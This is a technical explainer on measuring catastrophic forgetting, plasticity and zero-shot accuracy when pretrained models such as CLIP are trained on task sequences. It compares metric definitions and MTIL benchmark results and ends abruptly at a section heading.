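# Evaluating continual learning in large pretrained models: forgetting, plasticity and zero-shot accuracy across task sequences

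## How forgetting, plasticity and zero-shot accuracy are measured

Continual learning means training one model on a series of tasks, one after another. Ordinary training mixes all the data together, so every update to the network's weights reflects the whole problem. In continual learning, the model trains on the data for task A, and then the data for task B replace them. Both tasks use the same weights, but nothing in the training objective for B protects what the model learned on A. Accuracy on A therefore tends to fall, often steeply, while the model learns B. This effect is called catastrophic forgetting, and researchers have known of it since the late 1980s.

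Freezing a network after task A would prevent it from forgetting A, but it would then never learn task B. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar tradeoff when training penalizes changes to the weights. A strong penalty gives little forgetting but poor learning of new tasks, and a weak penalty gives the reverse. Retaining old tasks is usually called stability, and the ability to learn new ones is called plasticity. Plasticity can also decline by itself. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (Lillo and Cheney, 2026) distinguishes forgetting from this loss of plasticity, in which a network adapts slowly or not at all after long training, even if it has retained its old tasks well.

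Much of this vocabulary comes from research on small networks that started from random weights, and so had no abilities to lose before their first task. A pretrained model has already trained on broad data and can do many things that the task sequence never covers. Someone who adapts a language model to financial documents, for example, probably still wants it to write code. *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* (Wang, Zhang and Zheng, 2025) treats a pretrained model as already partway through a sequence, with its existing abilities as earlier tasks to protect. These abilities are hard to evaluate because nobody has a list of those earlier tasks. Evaluators of pretrained models therefore need to measure how much general ability survives, in addition to forgetting and plasticity.

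### Models, training methods and settings

Many experiments on this question use CLIP, a pretrained model with one encoder for images and one for text. Pretraining on image-caption pairs from the web taught the encoders to map images and text into a common space, where a picture of a heron lies close to the words for it. To classify an image, CLIP encodes a short sentence for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a heron", and picks the class whose sentence lies closest to the image (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *Continual Learning with Vision-Language Models via Semantic-Geometry Preservation*). This needs no training on the dataset, so evaluators can measure CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on any dataset whose classes have names. Comparing this accuracy before and after a task sequence shows how the sequence changed it.

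Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on new data. Plain fine-tuning takes no step against forgetting and usually serves as the lower baseline. The commonest remedies are these:

- Replay mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the training data for the current one. It works only for data that someone kept. Few users of a pretrained model have its pretraining data, so replay normally covers the task sequence and not the abilities that came before it.
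- Distillation trains a model to match the outputs of another model, often a frozen copy of itself from before the current task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, decided against it, because holding old predictions fixed also rules out any improvement on old tasks. Their own method, GEM, stores examples and uses them as a limit: the error on them may fall during later training but may not rise.
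- LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added beside them. It combines easily with the other two; He and colleagues use LoRA together with distillation.

Two experiments on the same datasets can pose different problems, depending on what information the model is given at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings. In the task-incremental setting, the model is always told which task an example belongs to. In the domain-incremental setting, it isn't told, but it doesn't need this information because every task has the same possible answers under new conditions (the same objects indoors and then outdoors, for example). In the class-incremental setting, each task adds new classes, and the model must choose among all the classes seen so far. If a model learns cats and dogs first and cows and horses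 later, only the class-incremental setting requires it to tell a cat from a cow.

A forgetting score is less informative in a setting where the task is known, because an engineer can avoid forgetting entirely by giving each task its own network. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits that arrive in five pairs. A model that knows an image comes from the fifth pair only has to choose between 8 and 9, where random guessing would be right half the time, but without that information it has to choose among ten digits. For CLIP, the evaluator determines the setting by supplying class descriptions for either one dataset or every dataset so far.

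### The accuracy table

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) introduced the field's standard way of recording results. After the model finishes each task, the evaluator tests it on every task, including those it hasn't trained on yet, and enters the results in a table where R(i,j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) still starts from this table.

Evaluating a pretrained model calls for two additions to the table of scores. The first is a row 0 with the model's scores before the sequence begins. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a comparison of eight ways to update a language model, includes this row. The second is at least one column for a control set, a dataset outside the sequence. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, lists MMLU (exam questions across many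 subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics) as common choices. Wang and colleagues use HumanEval, a set of programming problems, for language models and Flickr30K, a captioning dataset, for models that also take images.

The table below shows invented scores for a model that learns tasks A, B and C in that order. Bold type marks the score on each task just after the model trains on it.

| | Task A | Task B | Task C | Control set |
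|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 (pretrained model) | 40 | 60 | 50 | 65 |
| After A | **85** | 55 | 48 | 60 |
| After B | 90 | **92** | 45 | 55 |
| After C | 75 | 80 | **88** | 50 |

**Final average accuracy** is the mean of the last row over the tasks in the sequence: (75 + 80 + 88) / 3 = 81. It describes the model the user ends up with. Chen and colleagues warn that a high average may hide uneven results. Scores of 99, 99 and 45 would also average 81.

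**New-task accuracy**, the usual measure of plasticity, is the mean of the bold diagonal, (85 + 92 + 88) / 3 = 88.3. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) reports it as "learning accuracy". Few-shot measures, which test how well a model recovers from a handful of examples, are an alternative. A low new-task accuracy can mean either that the model has trouble learning new tasks or that the tasks are hard. To separate the two, Chaudhry and colleagues train a reference model on all the data up to that point and subtract the sequential model's new-task accuracy from the reference model's. They call the difference "intransigence". If the reference model reached 95 on task C, the intransigence would be 7.

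**Backward transfer** is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks between the moment of learning and the end. With T tasks, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define it as

BWT = [ (R(T,1) − R(1,1)) + … + (R(T,T−1) − R(T−1,T−1)) ] / (T − 1)

Task A went from 85 to 75 and task B from 92 to 80, so backward transfer is (−10 − 12) / 2 = −11. The average excludes task C because no training followed it. A large negative value is called catastrophic forgetting, but backward transfer can also be positive. On twenty tasks of rotated handwritten digits, with a single pass over the data, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measured a backward transfer of +0.05 for GEM, on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1. An ordinary network scored −0.08 with one pass over each task's data and −0.40 with five, and its final average accuracy fell from 0.53 to 0.43. Forgetting therefore depends on the training schedule as well as the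 method.

**Forgetting from the best score** came a year later, from Chaudhry and colleagues, as a correction. Backward transfer compares only two moments. In the invented table, accuracy on task A rose to 90 while the model trained on B and then fell to 75. Backward transfer counts a loss of 10, although the model had lost 15 from its peak. The corrected measure subtracts the final score from the best earlier one:

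forgetting on task j = (highest R(i,j) over rows 1 to T − 1) − R(T,j)

This gives 15 for task A and 12 for task B, an average of 13.5. With this correction, the measure tends to overstate the loss a little over a long sequence, because the best of many noisy scores is often high by chance.

Both measures also let gains within a task cancel out losses. In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) object to this on principle, because new learning can both improve and erode performance on an old task, and accuracy shows only the net effect. They instead define forgetting as a loss of consistency in the learner's own predictions from one update to the next, whether or not those predictions are correct. This definition is conceptually cleaner, but a user who wants to know whether the model still works on task A will still need to measure accuracy.

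**Forward transfer** is the effect of earlier training on tasks that the model has not yet trained on. Just before the model trained on task B, its accuracy on that task was 55, down from 60 in row 0. For task C, it was 45, down from 50. The average change is −5. Forward transfer matters for pretrained models because backward transfer only counts changes after the model has trained on each task, so it misses these earlier drops.

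**Control-set loss** is the drop in the last column, 65 − 50 = 15. In this example it is larger than both forgetting figures, and metrics computed only from the task columns don't measure it. Evaluators of CLIP often use three other scores, named Transfer, Average and Last, to summarise damage to zero-shot accuracy.

### One name, several formulas

Papers differ in how they compute "backward transfer". Wang and colleagues divide the summed change by the number of tasks, while Lopez-Paz and Ranzato divide it by the number of earlier tasks. For the invented table, the first method gives −22 / 3 = −7.3 and the second gives −22 / 2 = −11. The difference shrinks as sequences grow, with the first method giving a figure a third smaller in magnitude for three tasks and an eighth smaller for eight.

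In *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting*, Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues (2018) argue that a continually learning system should perform well throughout its life, so they average the change after every task, not only the last. Their average includes the temporary gain on task A (+5, −10, −12) and comes to −5.7. They also average accuracy over every score on or below the diagonal, which gives 85, compared with a final average of 81.

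*The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022), which covers image recognition, drops the subtraction. Its "backward transfer" is the plain average of the scores below the diagonal, here 90, 75 and 80, which gives 81.7. The paper states the change openly, and the purpose is to make the formula mirror the one for forward transfer. Readers would notice that 81.7 is a different kind of number, but −7.3 beside −11 is more troublesome because it looks like the result of a better method.

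Definitions of forward transfer vary even more, because there are several possible baselines. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato subtract the accuracy of a randomly initialised network. This made sense for networks trained from random initialisation, but for a pretrained model it counts everything gained from pretraining as transfer from the task sequence. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* subtracts row 0 instead. He et al. subtract nothing. Díaz-Rodríguez et al., who wanted a score that could not be negative, also subtract nothing and average every entry above the diagonal.

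Other measures compare the model with one trained on a single task. Chen and colleagues subtract the single-task model's accuracy from the sequential model's accuracy just before it trains on that task. The result is positive only if the sequential model, without training on the task, beats a model that has trained on it. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) makes the comparison just after training, which is closer to measuring plasticity. As a numerical example for all of these measures, suppose that a random network scores 10 on every task, a model trained only on B reaches 93, and a model trained only on C reaches 90.

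| Score | Baseline subtracted | Source | "Forward transfer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before training | None | He and colleagues | 50 |
| All entries above the diagonal | None | Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues | 49.3 |
| Just before training | Random network | Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | 40 |
| Just before training | Row 0 | *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* | −5 |
| Just before training | Single-task model | Chen and colleagues | −41.5 |
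| Just after training | Single-task model | *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* | −1.5 |

The model and the accuracy table are the same in every row. Only the version with row 0 isolates how training on the sequence changed the model's existing ability on tasks it has not yet trained on.

Measures of forgetting from the best score differ in where they look for that score. Chaudhry and colleagues search every row from the first task onward, while Chen and colleagues search only from the task's own training onward. Neither search includes row 0, which holds the pretrained model's scores before the sequence. If the model did better on a task then than at any point during the sequence, neither measure counts that first drop.

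### The untrained copy

Suppose someone skips the training and submits the pretrained model unchanged. Every row of its accuracy table then repeats row 0.

| Metric | Trained model | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Final average accuracy | 81 | 50 |
| New-task accuracy | 88.3 | 50 |
| Backward transfer | −11 | 0 |
| Forgetting from the best score | 13.5 | 0 |
| Forward transfer against row 0 | −5 | 0 |
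| Control-set loss | 15 | 0 |

The copy has a perfect score on every retention metric and also beats the trained model on forward transfer. Each of these metrics is the difference between two scores of the same model, which is zero if the model never changes. Only the first two lines of the table show that the copy learned nothing.

A final average is hard to interpret without knowing the model's accuracy before further training, which can be a hard baseline to beat. He and colleagues compare CLIP without further training to more than a dozen trained methods. On ImageNet-Sub, a subset of the ImageNet photographs, this baseline ends at 75.4 percent, above four of the trained methods, including one that stores old examples for replay (72.5). On CUB-200, a dataset of bird species, the baseline reaches only 51.2 percent, against 80.1 for He and colleagues' own method.

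Methods that learn only a little get a smaller version of the same advantage. Wang and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-14B on eight text tasks in three orders. When they updated only the normalisation layers, a tiny share of the weights, backward transfer stayed between −0.19 and +0.02, and the final average was about 22. Plain fine-tuning had backward transfer between −6.4 and −10.7 but a final average between 43 and 48. Ranking the two by forgetting alone would therefore favour the method that scores about half as well on the tasks.

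Lillo and Cheney encountered this problem in reinforcement learning, with agents that learn to navigate small grid-worlds. To address it, they report coverage, the share of tasks on which the agent reached a set standard just after training. The standard is normally 90 percent of the best success rate that agents trained from scratch achieve on that task. In one of their task orders, a method labelled DFF had backward transfer of −0.02 and coverage of 6 percent, while their own method had −0.41 and 70 percent. They also recompute the loss in performance over only the tasks the agent had learned, as a fraction of the score just after training. DFF still does better on this measure (−0.09 against −0.57), but its result covers very few tasks, so the corrected figure is of little use unless coverage is reported with it.

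Another response is to combine stability and plasticity into one score by taking their harmonic mean, which is low whenever either part is low. *Learning with Unlearning* defines stability as 1 plus backward transfer and plasticity as the normalised improvement on each new task. An untrained copy doesn't improve on new tasks, so its combined score is zero. *Continual Learning Beyond Experience Rehearsal and Full Model Surrogates* (2025) also uses a harmonic mean but defines stability as the average accuracy on earlier tasks, so the untrained copy in the example has a stability of 50 rather than a perfect score.

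Neither of these combined scores includes a control set, which can be a serious omission for a pretrained model. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model for images and text, on three types of questions about pictures. Replay throughout training gave the highest final average of any method they tried on that model, 62.0, with backward transfer of only −0.83. This result would rate as excellent on any combination of stability and plasticity, but the model's captioning score on Flickr30K fell from 26.2 to 8.9. Replay protected the tasks in the sequence, whose examples it stored, but not the model's older captioning ability.

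No single metric suffices, so an evaluator needs at least a measure of what the model learned, a measure of what it lost on earlier tasks, and a control set with a score from before the sequence. Combining these into one weighted total still requires choosing how much each should count. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues computed such a total from seven criteria, including memory and computation, on 100 image classes that arrived ten at a time. With equal weights, plain fine-tuning scored 0.514 and full retraining on all the data so far scored 0.513, although their average accuracies were 0.38 and 0.72. When accuracy counted for 40 percent of the total, fine-tuning scored 0.55 and retraining scored 0.62.

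## Eleven image datasets in a row: the Transfer, Average and Last scores

*Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Transfer, Average and Last scores and the Multi-domain Task Incremental Learning (MTIL) benchmark. Researchers were still publishing new MTIL results in November 2026.

Most earlier benchmarks split a single dataset into groups of classes, so every task had similar pictures. In MTIL each task is a whole dataset, and the 11 datasets have 1,201 classes in total. For each dataset, the table gives the accuracy of pretrained CLIP with no further training and of a separate copy fine-tuned on that dataset alone. The last two columns give the dataset's place in the benchmark's two task orders, Order I (alphabetical) and Order II (random).

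| Dataset | Content | Untouched CLIP | Separate copy | Order I | Order II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Aircraft types | 24.3 | 62.0 | 1 | 7 |
| Caltech101 | Everyday objects | 88.4 | 95.1 | 2 | 8 |
| CIFAR100 | Everyday objects | 68.2 | 89.6 | 3 | 11 |
| DTD | Textures | 44.6 | 79.5 | 4 | 9 |
| EuroSAT | Satellite images | 54.9 | 98.9 | 5 | 10 |
| Flowers | Flower species | 71.0 | 97.5 | 6 | 5 |
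| Food | Dishes | 88.5 | 92.7 | 7 | 2 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 59.4 | 99.6 | 8 | 3 |
| OxfordPet | Pet breeds | 89.0 | 94.7 | 9 | 4 |
| StanfordCars | Car models | 64.7 | 89.6 | 10 | 1 |
| SUN397 | Scenes | 65.2 | 81.8 | 11 | 6 |
| Mean | | 65.3 | 89.2 | | |

Zheng and colleagues used CLIP with the ViT-B/16 image encoder, a mid-sized vision transformer. They trained the model on each dataset for 1,000 steps of 64 images, or 64,000 images in all, regardless of the dataset's size. The model therefore goes through the 1,020 training images in Flowers about 63 times but doesn't complete one pass through the 87,003 in SUN397.

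MTIL is a task-incremental benchmark, so the model has to tell one aircraft from another but never an aircraft from a pizza.

A year earlier, in *Don't Stop Learning*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP on 80 object classes, either all at once or in eight sessions of ten, and then measured zero-shot accuracy on a separate set of 351 ImageNet classes. MTIL instead measures zero-shot accuracy on the datasets in the sequence that the model has not yet been trained on.

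### Three averages of one table

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KeepLoRA*, write the three scores out as formulas. In the notation of the accuracy table, with T datasets, the scores for dataset j are

Transfer = [ R(1,j) + … + R(j−1,j) ] / (j − 1), for every dataset except the first

Average = [ R(1,j) + … + R(T,j) ] / T

Last = R(T,j)

The published figure is the mean over datasets, so each dataset counts equally even though Food has 25,250 test images and Caltech101 has 1,736.

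In the invented example from the previous section, task B has one score from before its own training, 55. Task C has two, 48 and 45, which average 46.5. Transfer is therefore (55 + 46.5) / 2 = 50.75. Average uses all nine scores. The mean is 83.3 for A, 75.7 for B and 60.3 for C, and the mean of those three is 73.1. Last is another name for final average accuracy, which is 81 here.

None of the three scores subtracts a baseline, so a reader who sees only the Transfer score of 50.75 can't tell whether zero-shot ability went up or down. The original model in the example would have a Transfer score of (60 + 50) / 2 = 55, so 50.75 is a loss of 4.25 points.

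### Results in Order I

Zheng and colleagues compared their own method, ZSCL, with plain fine-tuning and four older methods. LwF ("learning without forgetting") distils from an earlier copy of the model, using the current task's images. LwF-VR, by Ding and colleagues, does the same but replaces class names with randomly generated word sequences. iCaRL uses replay, and WiSE-FT averages the fine-tuned weights with earlier ones.

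| Method | Transfer (I) | Average (I) | Last (I) | Transfer (II) | Average (II) | Last (II) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched CLIP | 69.4 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 65.4 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 44.6 | 55.9 | 77.3 | 46.6 | 56.2 | 67.4 |
| LwF | 56.9 | 64.7 | 74.6 | 53.2 | 62.2 | 71.9 |
| LwF-VR | 57.2 | 65.1 | 76.6 | 53.1 | 60.6 | 68.3 |
| iCaRL | 50.4 | 65.7 | 80.1 | 50.9 | 56.9 | 71.6 |
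| WiSE-FT | 52.3 | 60.7 | 77.7 | 51.0 | 61.5 | 72.2 |
| ZSCL | 68.1 | 75.4 | 83.6 | 64.2 | 74.5 | 83.4 |

In Order I, plain fine-tuning raised Last by 12 points over untouched CLIP but cut Transfer by almost 25. Some of the damage came very early, when training on 3,334 photographs of aircraft lowered accuracy on Caltech101's everyday objects from 88.4 to 67.1. Average also fell, by 9.4 points. Going by Last, the training was worthwhile for someone who needs only the finished model and only for these 11 datasets, but going by Average, it was not worthwhile for someone who uses the model on all of them throughout the sequence.

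ZSCL came close to keeping both. It adds three things to fine-tuning. The most important is distillation on a reference set of 100,000 ImageNet images and a collection of unrelated captions. During training, the model and a frozen copy of the original CLIP process the same reference images and captions. For each image, the similarities to all the captions give a probability distribution, and a term in the training loss pushes the model's distribution towards the frozen copy's. Another term does the same for each caption over the images. The images need no labels and the captions needn't describe them, because the frozen copy supplies the target. The second addition is a penalty on the squared distance between the current weights and a set of reference weights. The third is a running average of the weights, updated every 100 steps, because weights from different moments in training balance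 new learning and old ability differently.

Distillation alone brought Transfer to 58.9, Average to 70.5 and Last to 83.8. Adding the two techniques that act on the weights raised Transfer to 68.1 and left Last almost unchanged. In a simpler version of the method, using the previous task's model as the teacher instead of the original CLIP lowered Transfer from 56.8 to 53.9 and Last from 83.0 to 80.7. Zheng and colleagues attribute this drop to the previous model's drift from the original, which distillation passes on to the new model.

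### What the second order changes

Plain fine-tuning's Last score falls from 77.3 in Order I to 67.4 in Order II, although only the order of the datasets changes. (The paper's text has 65.3 for Order II, but the 11 per-dataset scores average 67.4.) About half of the drop comes from StanfordCars, which moves from tenth place to first. Its final accuracy falls from 77.3 percent to 24.0, far below CLIP's zero-shot accuracy of 64.7. CIFAR100 moves from third place to last, and its final accuracy rises from 65.8 to 88.1.

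The order of the datasets also affects which remedies seem to work. LwF's Last score is 2.7 points below that of plain fine-tuning in Order I but 4.5 points above it in Order II, so someone who ran only Order I, the alphabetical one, would conclude that LwF makes the final model worse. Among the four older remedies, iCaRL falls from first in Order I to third in Order II on Last, and from first to fourth on Average. ZSCL beats all four in both orders, and its Last score barely changes.

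Two orders are too few to tell how much variation is normal. *TASSO* (2026) reports results for eight orders, in which the accuracy of plain fine-tuning ranged from 68.7 to 78.0.

Transfer scores are hard to compare between orders because the baseline also changes. CLIP with no further training scores 69.4 in Order I and 65.4 in Order II, because Transfer leaves out the first dataset in each order. CLIP's 11 zero-shot scores add up to 718.2. Order I leaves out Aircraft, by far CLIP's lowest score at 24.3, so the other ten average 693.9 / 10 = 69.4. Order II leaves out StanfordCars, at 64.7, so the other ten average 653.5 / 10 = 65.35.

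Comparing raw Transfer scores across the two orders can therefore be misleading. ZSCL's score fell from 68.1 in Order I to 64.2 in Order II, but its loss relative to untouched CLIP barely changed, from 1.3 points to 1.2. Plain fine-tuning's score rose by only two points, from 44.6 to 46.6, while its loss shrank by six, from 24.8 to 18.8.

### How the scores weight the table

Because Transfer weights each dataset equally, the checkpoints (the models saved after each task) have very unequal weights. The second dataset in the order has only one checkpoint from before its training, while the eleventh has ten. The checkpoint after the first task enters the average of every later dataset, so it gets (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) / 10, or 29 percent, of the weight in the Transfer score. The checkpoint after the tenth task gets 1 percent.

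The final model doesn't count toward the Transfer score, because it has already trained on all eleven datasets. This is a serious gap, since the final model is the one people would use. MTIL can't detect damage to the final model's zero-shot ability without a control set, such as the one Ding and colleagues used.

The full accuracy table that Zheng and colleagues published for a variant of ZSCL without the weight penalty shows how little a late collapse lowers the scores. When this variant trained on MNIST, the eighth dataset in Order I, its accuracy fell from 83.3 to 50.4 on pets, from 51.7 to 24.4 on cars and from 67.9 to 55.0 on scenes. The model had not yet trained on any of the three, so these are losses of zero-shot ability. Together they took less than one point off a Transfer score of 62.2. Accuracy on flowers, which the model had already learned, fell from 96.1 to 66.3 in the same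 stage but recovered to 92.1 by the end without any more flower images, so the Last score doesn't reflect the temporary drop.

Average uses every checkpoint, but it mixes accuracy before and after training on each dataset, in proportions that depend on the order. All 11 scores for the first dataset come after training on it, while ten of the 11 for the last dataset come before. Suppose a model keeps CLIP's original accuracy on each dataset until it is trained on that dataset, and then matches the separately fine-tuned copy. This ideal model would have no forgetting and no loss of zero-shot ability in either order, but its Average, calculated from the first table, would be 79.2 in Order I and 77.2 in Order II. ZSCL came closer to the ideal in Order II (2.7 points short) than in Order I (3.8 points short), although its raw Average was lower in Order II.

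A model can raise its Last score by learning more in the first place as well as by forgetting less, although *DIMoE-Adapters* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the score as reflecting retention of earlier knowledge. The two full tables for ZSCL make it possible to separate learning from retention. With the weight penalty, accuracy just after training on each dataset averages 87.1 and backward transfer is −3.8. Without it, the figures are 88.7 and −4.7. The version without the penalty forgets more but also learns more, and its Last score is higher (84.5 against 83.6).

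### Results in 2025 and 2026

ZSCL's scores are now well behind the best. GIFT, from 2025, kept the idea of distilling on reference images but took the images from a generator, Stable Diffusion. Most later methods leave CLIP's weights alone or restrict how they can change. KeepLoRA is of the second kind: it confines LoRA updates to directions that matter little to the pretrained weights and to earlier tasks. A variant called KeepLoRA+ also stores a typical image feature for each class. DIMoE-Adapters freezes CLIP and adds small modules, some of them shared between tasks. So does DPW, the method of *Enhancing Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models via Dynamic Prefix Weighting* (2026). Mandalika, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *CREST*, combine one adapter for all tasks with a much smaller one for each. These are the Order I scores:

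| Method | Transfer | Average | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched CLIP | 69.4 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| ZSCL (2023) | 68.1 | 75.4 | 83.6 |
| GIFT (2025) | 69.3 | 77.3 | 86.0 |
| KeepLoRA+ (2026) | 69.9 | 79.0 | 88.2 |
| DPW (2026) | 70.4 | 79.3 | 88.3 |
| DIMoE-Adapters (2026) | 69.3 | 79.1 | 89.0 |
| CREST (2026) | 73.1 | 80.3 | 90.1 |
| Ideal sequence | 69.4 | 79.2 | 89.2 |

The 2026 methods have more or less reached the ideal sequence, and CREST has passed it. The ideal isn't a strict upper limit, since a better training recipe could also improve the separate copies. Matching the ideal is easy with enough storage. MTIL tells the model which dataset an image comes from, so 11 fine-tuned copies of CLIP, plus the original for unfamiliar datasets, would get exactly the ideal scores. A frozen CLIP with a small module for each task is a compressed version of the same solution. The methods therefore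 differ partly in how much they have to store, which none of the three scores measures. CREST adds about 23 million parameters in total for the 11 tasks.

Most of the progress since ZSCL has been in retention. In the full table for KeepLoRA+, accuracy just after training averages 88.5, only 1.4 points above ZSCL, but backward transfer is −0.4, compared with −3.8 for ZSCL. Task order also now has little effect on Last. KeepLoRA+ scores 88.2 in both orders, DPW 88.3 and 88.1, and CREST 90.1 and 89.7.

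Some methods now switch to the original CLIP for unfamiliar images, which changes what Transfer measures. DIMoE-Adapters compares each image with the datasets it has trained on and, if none is similar enough, hands the image to the frozen original CLIP. Its Transfer scores on CIFAR100, Food and StanfordCars are therefore identical to those of untouched CLIP, and on four other datasets they differ by only 0.1. *When Muon Meets Task Interference* (2026) describes a similar switch. This is a good way to keep zero-shot ability for users, but the Transfer score then depends on how reliably the switch recognises unfamiliar images, and gives little information about what training did to the adapted part of the model. *LADA* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) left out the Transfer scores of a rival method, RAIL, because they were just the accuracy of untouched CLIP. In CREST, the switch is a gate that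 fades out the image adapter when an image looks unfamiliar. In a version of the test without task identity, removing the gate lowered Transfer from 72.8 to 69.1 but Last only from 89.5 to 89.4.

Small differences in Transfer between papers are hard to trust. Qin and colleagues' results table gives untouched CLIP's mean over all 11 datasets, 65.3, above a column of Transfer scores. This makes their method's 69.3 look like a four-point gain, but the matching baseline is 69.4. Zero-shot scores also vary between papers. *Incremental Learning of Vision-Language Models via Task Subspace Projection and Dynamic LoRA* (2026) lists untouched CLIP at 92.9 on Caltech101, while Zheng and colleagues measured 88.4, perhaps because the class descriptions or test images differed. DPW's Transfer score on Caltech101 is also 92.9, which is 4.5 points above Zheng and colleagues' baseline but equal to the 2026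 paper's.

CREST's Transfer score of 73.1 warrants even more caution. Mandalika and colleagues describe Transfer as accuracy after the first task, whereas the original formula averages accuracy over every checkpoint before a dataset's turn. Their MNIST results fit their description better than the original formula. They report a Transfer score of 67.1, a Last score of 99.2 and an Average of 71.5. Under the original formula, seven checkpoints averaging 67.1 and four at about 99 would give an Average of nearly 79. The reported 71.5 makes more sense if zero-shot accuracy on MNIST fell after the first task, in which case the 73.1 overstates CREST's lead.

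Training budgets differ too. *ChordPrompt* (2025) allows 2,000 steps per dataset instead of the original 1,000, and *CMAP* (2026) allows ten full passes over the data. On SUN397, ten passes process nearly 14 times as many images as ZSCL did. CREST trains for up to 12 passes, and Mandalika and colleagues took the older methods' scores from an earlier paper, so longer training may explain some of the gap in Last.

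Papers differ on what information the model is given at test time. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (2026), a review of benchmarks, found that all of them fix whether the model is given the task's identity, but that some don't state which option they use. Descriptions of MTIL conflict. In KeepLoRA's experiments, the model chooses among the classes of the image's own dataset, as in the original benchmark, while Qin and colleagues describe MTIL as a setting without task identity.

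The benchmark also has a class-incremental version with the same 11 datasets, and its results can be very different. In Mandalika and colleagues' comparison for Order I, ZSCL's Last score drops from 83.6 to 77.6 in this version. MoE-Adapters, a 2024 method that sends each image through a few of many small modules, drops from 85.0 to 66.9, and its accuracy on EuroSAT's satellite images falls from 95.7 percent to zero. CREST loses only 0.6 points, because its router picks the right dataset for 95.4 percent of images. A simpler router that summarises each dataset with a single bell-shaped distribution is right for 64.2 percent, and CREST's Last score would be 84.8 with that router.

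The LADA experiments use a stricter version, X-TAIL, which drops CIFAR100 and includes classes from datasets the model hasn't yet trained on among the possible answers. With the full training data, ZSCL's Last score is 72.1 and LADA's is 86.9. The baseline problem recurs here. Untouched CLIP averages 57.7 over all ten datasets but 61.5 without Aircraft, which Transfer excludes, so ZSCL's Transfer score of 59.0 is a loss of 2.5 points, not a gain of 1.3.

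## Six datasets checked against ImageNet: how the training domain changes the result

MTIL does not measure the finished model's zero-shot ability. Zhang, Janson and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Overcoming Generic Knowledge Loss with Selective Parameter Update* by training CLIP on one dataset and then testing its zero-shot accuracy on a control set, ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes.

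The six datasets cover birds (Birdsnap and CUB-200), aircraft types, car models, traffic signs (GTSRB) and everyday objects (CIFAR100). Each run starts from the original CLIP and trains it on one dataset, split into ten tasks with different classes. The setting is class-incremental, so by the end of the car run CLIP has to choose among all 196 car models. Because each run stays within one kind of image, comparing the runs shows how the training domain affects the loss of older abilities.

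Three formulas summarise the N = 6 runs. For the run on dataset d, A(d) is the model's final accuracy on d, F(d) is its forgetting (the drop from its best earlier score), and C(d) is its final accuracy on ImageNet. The original CLIP's accuracy is A0(d) on d and C0 on ImageNet.

Accuracy gain = [ (A(1) − A0(1)) + … + (A(N) − A0(N)) ] / N

Average forgetting = [ F(1) + … + F(N) ] / N

ImageNet loss = [ (C0 − C(1)) + … + (C0 − C(N)) ] / N

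The gain subtracts the original model's accuracy, so an unmodified CLIP scores zero and a method that makes the model worse scores below zero. The MTIL scores don't subtract this baseline.

### From cars to traffic signs

Plain fine-tuning in this study updates all of CLIP's weights with the contrastive loss from its pretraining, which pulls each image towards its own caption and away from the other captions in the batch. The replay version can store about 4 percent of the dataset and draws half of each batch from stored examples of earlier tasks. The table gives final accuracy on the training dataset ("own") and on ImageNet, where the original CLIP scores 63.55.

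| Training dataset | Training images | Classes per task | Original CLIP, own | Plain, own | Plain, ImageNet | Replay, own | Replay, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 8,144 | about 20 | 64.63 | 51.64 | 52.25 | 69.08 | 58.07 |
| Birdsnap | 47,386 | 50 | 43.20 | 44.06 | 51.06 | 56.22 | 56.72 |
| CUB-200 | 5,994 | 20 | 55.13 | 45.74 | 44.30 | 64.07 | 51.30 |
| Aircraft | 6,800 | about 10 | 24.45 | 18.63 | 41.04 | 41.42 | 50.41 |
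| CIFAR100 | 50,000 | 10 | 68.25 | 46.26 | 26.53 | 82.86 | 42.10 |
| Traffic signs | 26,640 | 4 or 5 | 43.38 | 21.76 | 1.59 | 96.28 | 17.34 |

CLIP kept most of its ImageNet accuracy after plain fine-tuning on cars, but fell to 1.59 percent after plain fine-tuning on traffic signs, where random guessing would give 0.1 percent. Five of the six fine-tuned models were also less accurate than the original CLIP on the dataset they had trained on.

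Replay fixed that second problem in all six runs. It also reduced the average ImageNet loss from 27.42 points to 17.56, although the stored examples included no ImageNet pictures. But the traffic-sign model lost nearly three quarters of its ImageNet accuracy, even though its 96.28 percent accuracy on signs was the highest of any method in the study.

Much of replay's average result comes from traffic signs, which contribute 48 percent of its total accuracy gain and 44 percent of its total ImageNet loss. Without them, replay's average gain would be 11.6 points instead of 18.5, and its average loss 11.8 instead of 17.6. A study that used only the cars, aircraft and two bird datasets would have found that replay does fairly little harm to ImageNet accuracy.

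### Why some domains do more damage

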